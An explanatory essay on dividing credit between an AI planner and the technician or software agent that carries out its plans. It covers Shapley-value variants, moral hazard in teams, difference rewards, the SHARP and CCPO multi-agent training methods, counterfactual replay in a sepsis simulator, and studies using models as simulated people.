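Teams also have impossible cases, such as a planner with no executor. This coalition never occurs in a working repair shop, yet it determines half of the planner's credit in the absence version. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) make similar criticisms of Shapley explanations. The first proves that even exact values can give zero to an input that matters for a prediction and a positive amount to one that doesn't. The second suggests that this happens partly because the formula counts groups of inputs that it shouldn't, whereas in Shapley's original games every coalition is acceptable. It is hard to say whether every coalition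 is acceptable for a repair team, because a firm could send a plan to an empty workshop but would learn nothing about the plan by doing so.

Credit also depends on who counts as a player. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one input changes the credit of all the others, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose a second technician, just as good as the first, is available but idle. Either could do the job alone, and having both work on it would not improve the result. In the absence version, the planner then joins after at least one technician in two-thirds of the orders, so its credit rises from 0.125 to 0.167. Each technician gets 0.317, including the idle one, so the technician who did the repair gets less than half of the original 0.675.

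### When the plan comes first

Heskes and colleagues offer a way out of the catch-22. They value a group of inputs by what would happen if someone set those inputs and let everything downstream respond. In their example, season affects temperature, temperature affects bike rentals, and a model predicts rentals from temperature alone. Interventional values in Janzing's sense give season no credit, but *Causal Shapley values* give it some because a change of season would change the temperature.

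A plan affects a machine through the technician, just as season affects bike rentals through temperature, so we can apply the same calculation to one repair job. The players are now the plan and the technician's actions, instead of the planner and the technician. As before, this technician gets the AI plan on 60% of jobs and the standard plan on 40%, for an average success rate of 0.70. On this job, the technician gets the AI plan and the machine runs. Suppose the technician's actions determine whether the machine runs for this kind of fault. The credit to divide is then $1 - 0.70 = 0.30$.

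| Method | Credit for the plan | Credit for the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional values | 0 | 0.30 |
| Causal values, both orders | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Causal values, plan always first | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Interventional Shapley values pair the AI plan with actions from any of this technician's jobs, including jobs under the standard plan. The success rate then stays at 0.70, so the plan gets no credit. COMA's baseline gives a planner zero credit for the same reason.

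With causal Shapley values, the technician can respond to the AI plan, which raises the expected success rate to 0.80. The plan adds 0.10 if it joins first. If it joins second, the technician's actions have already determined the result, so the plan adds nothing. Its average contribution is 0.05.

Conditional values would match causal ones here if the planner chose its plans at random.

The last row uses the *asymmetric Shapley values* of Frye and colleagues, who count only the orders in which causes join before their effects. They tested the method on a neural network that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Sex got relatively little credit when all orders counted equally. When sex, age, race and native country had to join before inputs such as occupation and marital status, sex got the most credit of any input, because it helps to predict those later inputs.

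Frye and colleagues argue against symmetry because, when one thing completely determines another, we may want to give all the credit to the cause. Their argument fits the case of a technician who always does exactly what the plan specifies. Knowing the plan is then as good as knowing the actions, so ordinary causal Shapley values split the credit evenly between them. If the plan is always added before the actions, it gets all the credit.

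For the repair job, putting the plan first doubles its credit, from 0.05 to 0.10. In the earlier replacement version, the same rule lowers the planner's credit from 0.175 to 0.10 and raises the technician's from 0.125 to 0.20. In the absence version, it leaves the planner with nothing and gives the technician the full 0.80. (The two figures of 0.10 come from different comparisons and match only by chance.)

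The rule has opposite effects because the technician's role differs between the two calculations. In the single-job calculation, the technician reads and responds to the plan from the start, so a plan that joins first gets credit for everything it leads the technician to do. In the coalition table, the technician is absent when the plan joins first, and then gets credit for the whole interaction on joining, as the last party to join always does.

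Heskes and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a model whose output is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. Knowing the state of only one switch doesn't help predict the output. Ordinary Shapley values give each switch 1/4 when the output is 1. If the analyst declares that the first switch comes before the second, asymmetric values give the first switch 0 and the second 1/2, even if the first has no effect on the second. Kumar and colleagues consider this kind of sensitivity to prior assumptions a significant limitation, but Heskes and colleagues think asymmetric values may still be preferable when events have a clear order in time.

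When a technician reads a plan once and then carries it out, the causal order is clear, with the planner first. The order is less clear if the technician reports back halfway through and the planner revises the plan. *shapr* (2025), a package that computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values, requires the user to supply the causal order.

### Shares that must add up

People change their behavior when a credit rule determines their pay or grades, so a rule can look fair and still make the team worse. In a classic result, *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) shows that if an employer sees only a team's total output, not each member's effort, and divides all of that output among the members, no division can make everyone willing to put in the efficient amount of effort.

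Suppose a running machine is worth $100, which the technician and the company that sells the planning service split equally. An extra check would take effort that the technician values at $15, and it would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth $20. The check is worthwhile, but the technician would get only $10 of that $20 and so skips it. The planner is a program and has no effort to save, but the company faces the same choice whenever it decides whether to pay for more testing.

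A different split can't solve this for both parties. Each party bears the full cost of its own effort, so it will put in the efficient amount only if it also receives the full value added by its last bit of effort. Each party's pay would have to rise by a dollar whenever output rose by a dollar, but one extra dollar of output can't cover two extra dollars of pay.

In his lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*, Border (2004) calls this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules and so excludes, for example, a bonus for reaching a target. His full proof starts from efficient effort and considers, for each party in turn, what happens if that party slacks off just enough to lower output by a dollar. The party would save about a dollar's worth of effort. The employer can't tell who slacked, so to deter everyone it has to cut each party's pay by about a dollar. In a team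 of $n$, total pay must then fall by about $n$ dollars, although output has fallen by only one.

The solution is to stop requiring that the shares add up to the whole output. In Border's example, each member gets a fixed payment that more than compensates for their effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. The payments total less than the output, so someone outside the team must keep the rest. Holmstrom sees this as an important job for a firm's owner. In Border's model, output depends only on effort, so it falls short only if somebody slacked. But a repair can also fail through bad luck, such as a loose connector, and technicians may not tolerate losing a whole fee that way for long.

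Later work found exceptions, including one that resembles a planner and an executor. *Efficiency in sequential partnerships* (Strausz, 1999) shows that shares that add up to the output can lead to efficient work when members act one after another and learn something about what earlier members did. A technician sees the plan before acting, but may not be able to tell a carefully tested plan from a hasty one that reads well.

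*Joint Production in Teams* considers outputs with several measurable dimensions. By its formula, two parties who each choose a single level of effort generally need at least three dimensions. For a repair, these might be whether the machine runs, how long it keeps running and how many parts the job used. According to Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work when members dislike risk. A "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result, sometimes does, though few employers would want to use one.

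### Credit for the wrong choice

An employer who pays by Shapley value uses more information than the total output, so Holmstrom's theorem doesn't directly apply. But Shapley credit has a related problem, because it can rise when output falls. Suppose this technician practices a lot with the standard plan and gets careless with the AI plan, so that the success rate rises from 0.55 to 0.65 with the standard plan and falls from 0.80 to 0.75 with the AI plan. The firm uses the AI plan, so fewer machines run. Yet in the absence version, the technician's credit rises from 0.675 to 0.70, because half of it depends on how well the technician would do without the planner. The technician's difference reward, measured against a typical technician, falls as it should, from 0.20 to 0.15.

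Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, require that an agent never get more blame for a team's shortfall because it switched to behavior that improves the team's result while the others carry on as before. The Shapley value does not meet this requirement. A simpler rule, which blames each agent for the improvement it could have made on its own, does meet it, but can assign more total blame than the whole shortfall, or very little when agents could do better only by changing together.

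*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), a paper on paying creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content, argues that Shapley payments can give a group of contributors a reason to break away. It proposes the *least core*, which sets payments to make the most any group could gain by leaving as small as possible. For one planner and one technician, the least core gives the same payments as Shapley values, 0.125 and 0.675.

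Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove that the conflict between fair shares and good incentives goes beyond the Shapley value. In their model, a creator can produce the same result in several ways, such as writing software from scratch or building on someone else's library, and some ways are worth more to society than others. They show that no credit rule can satisfy efficiency, the null player axiom and a weakened form of additivity while also ensuring that the creator earns the most credit by choosing the most valuable option.

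Efficiency and the weakened additivity imply that credit depends only on the option the creator chose. Suppose the library is worth 1 and needs nothing from the creator, while the creator's own version is worth 0.01. The creator is a null player if the library is chosen and gets 0, but gets 0.01 for choosing the inferior version, and so chooses it. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that the loss can be arbitrarily close to total.

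A technician deciding whether to override a plan can face the same conflict. Say the AI's plan succeeds 80% of the time when followed, and the technician succeeds 55% of the time without it. A technician who ignores the plan does the job alone and gets all 0.55 of the credit. If the technician follows it and we count only the value of carrying out the AI's plan, neither party could have done that without the other, so each gets 0.40. The technician therefore gets more credit for overriding the plan, even though this lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points.

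The absence version avoids this trap because it counts what the technician would have achieved without the AI plan. Following the plan then earns 0.675, more than 0.55. Doron-Arad and Mossel allow for this. Their theorem takes the coalition values of the chosen option as fixed, but those values can be set using counterfactuals. So whether a technician has a reason to follow a good plan can depend on what "without the planner" means.

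They also show that dropping the weakened additivity axiom removes the conflict. One rule that then works splits the result equally among everyone who could have contributed under any of the options. The technician would get 0.40 for following the plan and 0.275 for overriding it, and so would follow it. But this brings back Holmstrom's problem. If following the plan takes extra effort worth 0.15, the team's gain of 0.25 still justifies it, but the technician gains only 0.125 and so won't follow the plan.

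Difference rewards avoid both problems because each party's reward rises and falls by the full change in the outcome, but the rewards don't add up to the value of that outcome. Suppose the firm pays the technician and the planning company each the full value of the result minus a fixed $40. When a machine runs, each receives $60, and the firm pays out $120 for a result worth $100. When it fails, each owes the firm $40. At a success rate of 80%, the firm breaks even on average, and both parties have a strong incentive to get machines running. But the firm loses $20 on every success and makes $80 on every failure, so it would be unwise to have the firm supply the spare parts.

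## Experiments in which planner and executor are both software

A developer training a team of programs can use difference rewards, which credit each program with the team's outcome minus the outcome without that program. The developer can measure the second outcome by running the team again with that program disabled. The credits may add up to more than the team's outcome, but this isn't a problem because programs don't need to be paid. These are about the best conditions credit assignment will ever have, and the gains so far are modest.

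### Crediting the workers, and the planner through them

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a team of language-model agents to answer factual questions. A planner breaks the question into subtasks, workers search the web and report back, and the planner writes the final answer. One model, Qwen3-8B, plays every role under different instructions. The training method, SHARP, gives every member a shared reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then adds credit for the member's own contribution. A much smaller third reward encourages valid use of the search tools.

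To work out a worker's credit, SHARP masks that worker's report and has the planner answer without it. If $R(\tau)$ is the score of the original run and $R(\tau^{\setminus m})$ is the score with worker $m$ masked, the credit is

$$c_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m}).$$

One test question asks what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. A worker reports the correct figure, 92%. The planner answers correctly with this report but guesses 85% when it is masked, so the worker's credit is $1 - 0 = 1$. A worker whose report makes no difference gets 0, and a worker whose report turns a right answer into a wrong one gets −1. The paper presents this as an approximation to the Shapley value, but it is a difference reward, because it compares the full team only with the team minus one worker.

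SHARP never masks the planner or swaps its plan. It gives the planner a scaled average of its workers' positive credits:

$$c_{\text{planner}} = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max(c_m, 0),$$

where $M$ is the number of workers and $\lambda$ is a constant. The table shows what this rewards when there are two workers and $\lambda$ is 1.

| What happened | Workers' credits | Planner's credit |
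|---|---|---|
| Right answer, which needed both reports | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, which needed one report | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Right answer, and both workers found the same fact | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 or −1 each | 0 |

The planner gets the most credit when it needs every one of its workers, which doesn't necessarily mean its plan is good. Sending two workers to find the same fact may be sensible if searches often fail, but it earns the planner no credit when both succeed. The credit also depends on what the planner would have guessed with the report masked. If that guess had been 92%, the same plan and report would have earned zero.

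SHARP compares plans through the shared reward, not through the formula. It runs the team eight times on each question and compares each run's reward with the average for that question. If one way of dividing up the question leads to more right answers, the planner learns to prefer it. A planner needs this kind of comparison, in which the workers can respond differently to each plan. The extra planner credit is a large bonus, because SHARP gives it the same weight as the shared reward.

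### What the extra credit achieved

The closest comparison is with MATPO, an earlier method that trains a similar planner and workers on the shared reward alone. SHARP scored higher on all four question-answering tests:

| Test | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

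SHARP's average gain over MATPO is 1.75 points, or about 6% of MATPO's score. The paper's headline gain of 14.05% over multi-agent methods is relative to the mean of four methods, including an untrained team.

The paper also reports accuracy with each credit term used alone on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. Accuracy was 47.00 with neither term, 47.60 with only the planner's, 48.00 with only the workers' and 50.76 with both. The two terms add 0.60 and 1.00 separately but 3.76 together, so most of the gain comes from their interaction and can't be assigned to either one. The gain may also be partly luck, because the test has only 200 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. Rewarding the planner also changes the workers, because one model plays both roles.

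Computing all the credits nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% less text per question. SHARP also raised the share of worker calls with positive credit from 11.03% to 12.96% and cut the share with negative credit from 5.48% to 4.40%. More than 80% of calls still made no difference to the score.

A worker can get negative credit for a correct report. In one example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties didn't exist yet, so the planner answered "no formal party". The benchmark's answer was "Democratic-Republican", which the planner gave when the report was masked, so the worker's credit was −1.

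### Removing the planner

CCPO, the method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, does remove the planner. Its team has a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning about a math problem, and a Solver, which reads the reasoning and gives the answer. For the comparison, the Solver gets the problem without the reasoning. The Thinker's credit is

$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}.$$

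In CCPO, the Solver writes a fresh answer when it works alone. If its actions were instead kept fixed while the plan was swapped, the Thinker would get zero credit. The Solver gets no removal credit, because without it there is no answer to score. Its reward combines the joint and solo results, with more weight on the joint result if the Thinker has been helpful recently.

CCPO strictly requires that the comparison run not depend on what the removed agent wrote in the run being scored. Subtracting the solo result then leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, for the same reason that COMA's baseline does. Otherwise, training can favor the wrong plan. Suppose plan A explains a fault so well that technicians who read it succeed 80% of the time, and would still succeed 75% of the time if the plan were then taken away. Plan B is a bare list of steps. Technicians succeed 70% of the time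 with it and 50% after losing it. Plan A gets a credit of 0.05 and plan B gets 0.20, although technicians fix more machines with plan A.

CCPO meets the rule by running the Solver from scratch, without the Thinker's reasoning. SHARP may break it, because it masks one worker while preserving the others' interactions. Suppose one worker finds out who directed a film, and the planner then asks a second worker where that director was born. When SHARP masks the first worker, the second worker's report may still name the director. The first worker would then get no credit for a fact that the whole answer depended on.

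Following the rule means that the solo result can't help distinguish good reasoning from bad on the same problem, because it doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. CCPO samples four joint attempts and four solo attempts per problem and pairs them up. If all four joint attempts succeed, training on the shared reward treats them as equally good, but CCPO gives more credit to those that happen to be paired with failed solo attempts, and that difference is noise.

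The paper proves that removal credit can reduce noise, but the proof compares it with a shared reward with nothing subtracted. GRPO, the training algorithm in the main experiments, already subtracts the average reward for each problem. If CCPO beats the shared reward, the reason is probably something other than this noise reduction, perhaps the Solver's mixed reward.

The results are mixed. With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five sets of math problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, it scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher with all four models. On AMC23, a much smaller set, it scored 10 to 15 points higher with three models and 12.5 points lower with the fourth. With a different training algorithm, it won seven comparisons, lost five and tied three. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared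 reward.

The same paper also tested a much simpler method, in which the Thinker and the Solver rate themselves and each other. The ratings adjust each one's reward slightly, but the reward still depends mostly on whether the answer is correct. This method did better than CCPO in six comparisons, worse in six and the same in three. It needs no solo runs, so people could use it too, although they may have reasons to rate themselves generously.

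Removing the planner seems better suited to measuring its average credit than to training it. The paper tested three of its CCPO-trained teams on MATH500 with and without the Thinker. Removing the Thinker lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 56.4%, from 53.4% to 52.0% and from 77.6% to 76.0%. So the Thinker added between 1.4 and 4.6 percentage points to these Solvers' accuracy. A manager deciding whether to buy a planning service would want this kind of number.

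### Separating skill from luck

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* deals with a single agent that takes many actions, so it doesn't divide credit between partners. It does address another part of the repair problem, that a good result may be due to chance. The method treats each action as a player in Shapley's sense and computes coalition values from replays with default actions.

In the main test, the agent takes 100 actions, of which at most two matter. The first action chooses between two branches. On the "skill" branch, the last action decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0. On the "luck" branch, a coin flip decides the reward, whatever the agent does next. A good method should therefore give the last action no credit on the luck branch, even when the agent earns 1.

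The new method did so, and it also gave the first action more credit for choosing skill than for choosing luck. None of the earlier methods in the paper's comparison got both right. When the rewards had no other noise, several earlier methods still learned the task as well as the new one or better. When random noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, far more than the 1 point at stake, the new method did best and two standard ones failed. The replay reuses the recorded noise wherever the situation and action are unchanged, so that noise cancels when the two results are subtracted. Replaying doubled the work in each run, but the method needed at most a quarter as many runs.

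Another test required a chain of up to 25 correct actions and offered a smaller reward for quitting at any point. Every method started with one recorded success to learn from. The earlier methods failed by 15 steps, while the new one kept working on longer chains when it also replayed its most informative runs more often. Its success rate still fell on the longest chains, because randomly replacing actions nearly always breaks the sequence. With 16 replays per run, it didn't reduce the total amount of simulation.

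When a replay departs from the recording, the method draws new random noise, because it assumes that the luck an agent had in one situation gives no information about the luck it would have had in another. According to the paper, this assumption doesn't restrict which tasks the method can handle, because any such task can be described by a causal model with independent noise. But the credit assigned in a single case still depends on the assumption, because data alone can't determine it.

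In the repair example, the AI plan succeeds 60% of the time with a typical technician, and the standard plan succeeds 50% of the time. The table gives the AI plan's credit on one job, relative to the standard plan, under two assumptions.

| Assumption | Credit if the machine runs | Credit if it doesn't | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck under the two plans is independent | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
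| The AI plan never spoils a job the standard plan would fix | 0.17 | 0 | 0.10 |

Both assumptions give the right average, so a developer could train a planner with either one. But if a firm paid for each success in proportion to its single-case credit, it would pay three times as much under the first assumption.

The choice of default also affects how credit is split here. In a small puzzle, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. With random actions as the default, the credit was spread almost evenly over the 13 steps. With a default that walks toward the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit. It went instead to fetching the key, opening the door and the walking steps that the default would have got wrong.

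### What these methods need from an executor

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, explains when re-running a task with one thing changed gives an unbiased estimate of that change's effect. Both runs must start from the same restored state and follow the same rules afterwards, including how later actions are chosen and how the result is scored. The average difference between the runs is then the estimate. Even software doesn't always meet these conditions. Zhang warns that feeding a saved transcript back into a language model may not restore its exact internal state, and doesn't restore a web page that has since changed.

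Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a full Shapley calculation for a team with a planner, a database agent and an analyst. To value a coalition, they would replay the recorded run up to the first turn of an agent outside the coalition. From there, the agents in the coalition would continue with the same random seeds, while those outside it would follow a fixed default. They haven't tested the proposal, and it would require a lot of control over the team.

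| What the method needs | How the software teams supplied it | The same thing with a technician |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | The skill-and-luck method replays a run from its recording, as the proposal by Yang and colleagues would | The machine is already repaired, and the technician remembers doing it |
| Masking | SHARP hides a worker's report, and CCPO withholds the Thinker's reasoning | Nobody can unread a plan |
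| Many runs | SHARP trained on at least 46,000 team runs, and one pass of CCPO through its 7,500 training problems takes 30,000 joint and 30,000 solo attempts | Each run takes a broken machine and perhaps an hour of work |
| A fixed policy | CCPO's proofs hold the other agent fixed while one learns, and the skill-and-luck replays draw new actions from a known policy | The technician learns from every job, and nobody can sample what they would have done |

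Records don't make up for the missing resets, even though a large employer may well have records of 30,000 repairs. Zhang proves that it may be impossible to tell from a log of what happened even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a technician skips step four on half of all jobs, for unrecorded reasons, and every machine runs. At least two explanations fit that log. Perhaps step four would have ruined the machines on which the technician skipped it and was optional on the rest, so always skipping it would fix every machine and never skipping it would fix only half. Or perhaps step four was optional on the machines on which the technician skipped it and essential on the rest, so never skipping it would fix every machine and always skipping it would fix only half.

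## Studies that put a model in the human's place

If a person can't repeat a task under a different plan, researchers can run a model of that person instead. To study a technician's repair, for example, they give the model a broken machine and a plan, see what it does, then change the plan and run it again. This works only if the model responds to plans as the technician would. Splitting the credit for one particular repair also requires the model to respond as the technician would have that day, with the same hunches and distractions. A model could match the technician's habits perfectly over a year of repairs and still be wrong about that day.

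### Replaying a single case

In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues replay single cases with a *structural causal model*. Such a model treats every event as a function of its recorded causes and a noise term $U$:

$$\text{action} = f(\text{situation}, U).$$

The noise stands for everything that nobody recorded, such as mood or luck. Once $U$ has a value, the same situation always leads to the same action. The replay then takes three steps:

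- Abduction: work out which noise values could have produced what happened.
- Action: change one thing, such as the plan.
- Prediction: recompute everything that follows, using the same noise.

Usually many noise values fit the record, so the algorithm draws some at random (100 in the experiments) and averages the results.

Suppose that $U$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that with a typical technician the machine runs under the AI plan if $U$ is at most 0.60 and under the standard plan if $U$ is at most 0.50. If the machine ran under the AI plan, $U$ was between 0 and 0.60. The standard plan would also have worked for five-sixths of that range, so the AI plan's credit for this repair is one-sixth, or about 0.17.

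A different model fits the same success rates. In it, the machine runs under the standard plan when $U$ is *above* 0.50. The standard plan still works half the time, but both plans now work only when $U$ is between 0.50 and 0.60, so the AI plan's credit is 0.83.

*Noise monotonicity* rules out the second model. It assumes that the possible values of each variable have an order, and that raising the noise never moves the variable backward in that order, whatever the situation:

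$$u_1 < u_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, u_1) \le f(x, u_2) \quad \text{for every situation } x.$$

In the first model, raising $U$ can only turn "runs" into "fails". In the second, this also holds under the AI plan, but under the standard plan raising $U$ can only turn "fails" into "runs".

The assumption is harder to judge for human actions, which often have no natural order. Suppose a technician responds to the two plans with these probabilities:

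| | Follows the plan | Improvises | Calls a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI plan | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard plan | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

One day the technician gets the AI plan and calls a supervisor. If the actions are ordered "follow, improvise, call", calling takes up the top fifth of the noise range, and those noise values lead to improvising under the standard plan. If the order is "call, follow, improvise", calling takes up the bottom fifth, and those values lead to following under the standard plan. Both models match the table exactly, but under the standard plan the technician would certainly have improvised in the first model and certainly have followed the plan in the second.

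Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that for any choice of orders, some noise-monotonic model reproduces all the observed probabilities, so more observations of the same variables can't rule out the assumption or settle which order is right. They also note that the effects they study can't be identified even with experimental data.

They tested how much the order matters in a simple game with a known causal model, where six programs cross a graph and try to end up evenly spread out. Assuming the wrong order could cause large errors, but the exact reverse of the right order did little harm, which makes sense because it pairs up the same responses. The estimates also held up fairly well when the analyst's figure for how often each program acted at random was off by up to 5 percentage points.

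### Effects through agents and through states

An *agent-specific effect* is the part of an action's effect that passes through the later choices of particular agents, such as a clinician's reaction to a different recommendation from an AI. Triantafyllou and colleagues find the part that passes through the clinician by keeping the AI's actual actions but having the clinician act as they would have if the AI had recommended the alternative.

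Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, extend this idea to split up the whole effect. Let $a$ be the action that an agent took and $r$ what all the agents did afterwards. Let $a'$ be an alternative action and $r'$ what the agents would have done after it. If $Y(a,r)$ is the outcome, then

$$Y(a',r') - Y(a,r) = \underbrace{Y(a,r') - Y(a,r)}_{\text{through agents}} + \underbrace{Y(a',r') - Y(a,r')}_{\text{through states}}.$$

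The *state* here is the condition of the world, such as the patient's blood pressure. Each term is an average over the noise values that fit the record.

In one simulated case, a clinician accepted an AI's recommendation of antibiotics and mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually failed. In the model, replacing ventilation with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, would have given the patient an 82% chance of success. Of those 82 percentage points, 37.4 came through the later choices of the clinician and the AI, and 44.6 through the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician might deserve 73.5% of the blame for that decision instead of all of it, because a clinician may not be able to foresee how the AI will respond later.

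The formula changes the agents' responses before it changes the action, so any interaction between the two counts as an effect through states. Changing the action first would be just as logical but would move the interaction into the agents' part. Shapley values that count only one order of joining depend on the chosen order in the same way.

The method then divides the agents' part among them using Shapley values, where an agent joins a coalition by responding to the alternative action instead of repeating what it actually did. It divides the states' part across time steps, according to how much knowing the noise at each step would reduce the analyst's uncertainty about the effect.

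### The simulated clinician

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of the eight possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation, and a clinician accepts it or chooses another. The treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves the hospital sooner.

The clinician is a program whose treatment choices the researchers computed from the simulator's own rules. A "trust" parameter sets how likely the program is to accept the AI's recommendation. To give the clinician a reason to override the AI, the researchers trained the AI on slightly wrong rules, which overstated the benefit of antibiotics and understated that of vasopressors.

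The researchers generated 600 cases in which treatment failed and found 8,728 single alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When they measured the effects through the AI and through the clinician separately, the two didn't add up to the effect through both together, and the discrepancy was as large as 95%. The Shapley split, by definition, always adds up to the combined effect.

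As trust rose, the clinician's share fell, and it reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. This result is a sensible check on the arithmetic, but it follows from how the researchers modeled the clinician. If the clinician never overrides the AI, no effect can pass through the clinician's decisions. A real clinician who carefully checked every recommendation and accepted them all would get the same zero as one who never checked any.

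A trust parameter also leaves out much of what makes human overrides valuable. The technician who smells burnt insulation overrides the plan because of information the planner lacks. The programmed clinician has better information about the simulator's rules than the AI does, but its chance of using that information depends on a number the researchers chose.

The earlier sepsis experiment in *Agent-Specific Effects* better shows how misleading a total effect can be. At a trust level of 0.6, the researchers looked at alternative AI recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by more than 80 percentage points. For close to 40% of them, the effect through the clinician alone was above 75 points. In those cases, the alternative would have worked largely because the clinician would have responded differently. How often this happens in hospitals depends on how real clinicians respond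 to advice.

The researchers didn't know the true causal model behind the simulator, so they had to assume an order for each variable. They repeated the analysis with five other random sets of orders and saw much the same average patterns. This suggests that averages over thousands of actions don't depend much on the assumed orders, but the credit for a single action could still change with them. Triantafyllou and colleagues mention bounds as an alternative to such assumptions.

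### The gridworld planner

The same paper includes an experiment with a planner that can't act on the world directly. Two programs, trained by trial and error, carry colored objects across a grid to matching delivery points. A language model sends them instructions on what to pick up and where to take it. Pink objects are worth more than green ones, but the pink route has heavier random penalties.

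In the recorded run, the planner told both programs to deliver pink objects, and the team earned 183.2 points. The researchers then asked what would have happened if the second program had picked up a green object instead. The planner would have responded by sending that program to the green delivery point. In one replay, this raised the score to 199.0.

The method gave the planner no credit for its part in this. It computes the planner's share by changing the planner's later instructions while keeping the moves both programs actually made, so nothing on the grid changes. It computes the second program's share by having that program move as it would have after the new instruction. The second program therefore gets all the credit that passes through agents, even though it went to the right place because the planner redirected it. COMA's baseline gives a planner zero credit for the same reason.

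In an appendix, the researchers instead changed the planner's action, making it tell the second program to pick up the green object. The second program followed the instruction, so the expected effect on the score was the same as before. This time the method attributed the whole effect to the second program's response and none to changes in the state.

The planner's instruction clearly mattered in that version, because changing it changed the score. The decomposition describes how the effect reached the score, and an instruction can affect the score only through someone who carries it out. An analyst who wants to know the planner's credit should therefore use the total effect of changing its instruction, not the planner's share of the effect of someone else's action.

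The researchers had built the gridworld and had the programs that acted in it, so they could compute the true answers directly. Their estimates matched those answers to within the standard error.

### Testing human models against people

Some human models learn from recordings of people, which should make them more realistic than a trust parameter. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) tested such models in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They paired four trained programs with learned human models and then with 36 students, about two-thirds of whom had never played. In one kitchen either player could do the whole job alone, while in the other the players had to cooperate. The table gives the average scores.

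| Program | Optional cooperation, human model | Optional cooperation, people | Required cooperation, human model | Required cooperation, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

Every program did worse with people than with the human model, and the ranking also changed, which may matter more to a developer. In the first kitchen, HSP was the best partner for the human model but only the third best for people, while COLE went from joint last to first. If COLE is the default, HSP's difference reward is +60 with the human model and −35 with people. The student sample was small, and some of these gaps may be due to chance, but the drop from 160 to 41 is hard to explain by chance.

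Many researchers now use language models to simulate people, because a developer can tell a model to act as a patient or a customer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared such simulated users with real ones in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home.

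When the researchers gave the full description directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a condition.

Some information got lost in each direction. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. A person who drops a correct suggestion is overriding the planner, perhaps without realizing it.

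Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models that had the same descriptions and could consult the same chatbots. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of medical problem and chatbot, the ten simulated users either all chose correctly or all chose incorrectly.

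The simulated users weren't much help in predicting which problems people would find hard, either. When they did 10 points better on one problem than on another at choosing a course of action, real users did only 2 to 3 points better on average, depending on the chatbot. For naming a condition, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

These errors are large enough to change the conclusion about whether the chatbots helped. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, so its success rate was about 13 percentage points higher. If the researchers had replaced the real chatbot users with the simulated ones, the chatbots would have seemed to raise the rate by at least 12 points. A fairer simulation would also replace the control group, but the researchers simulated only the chatbot groups.

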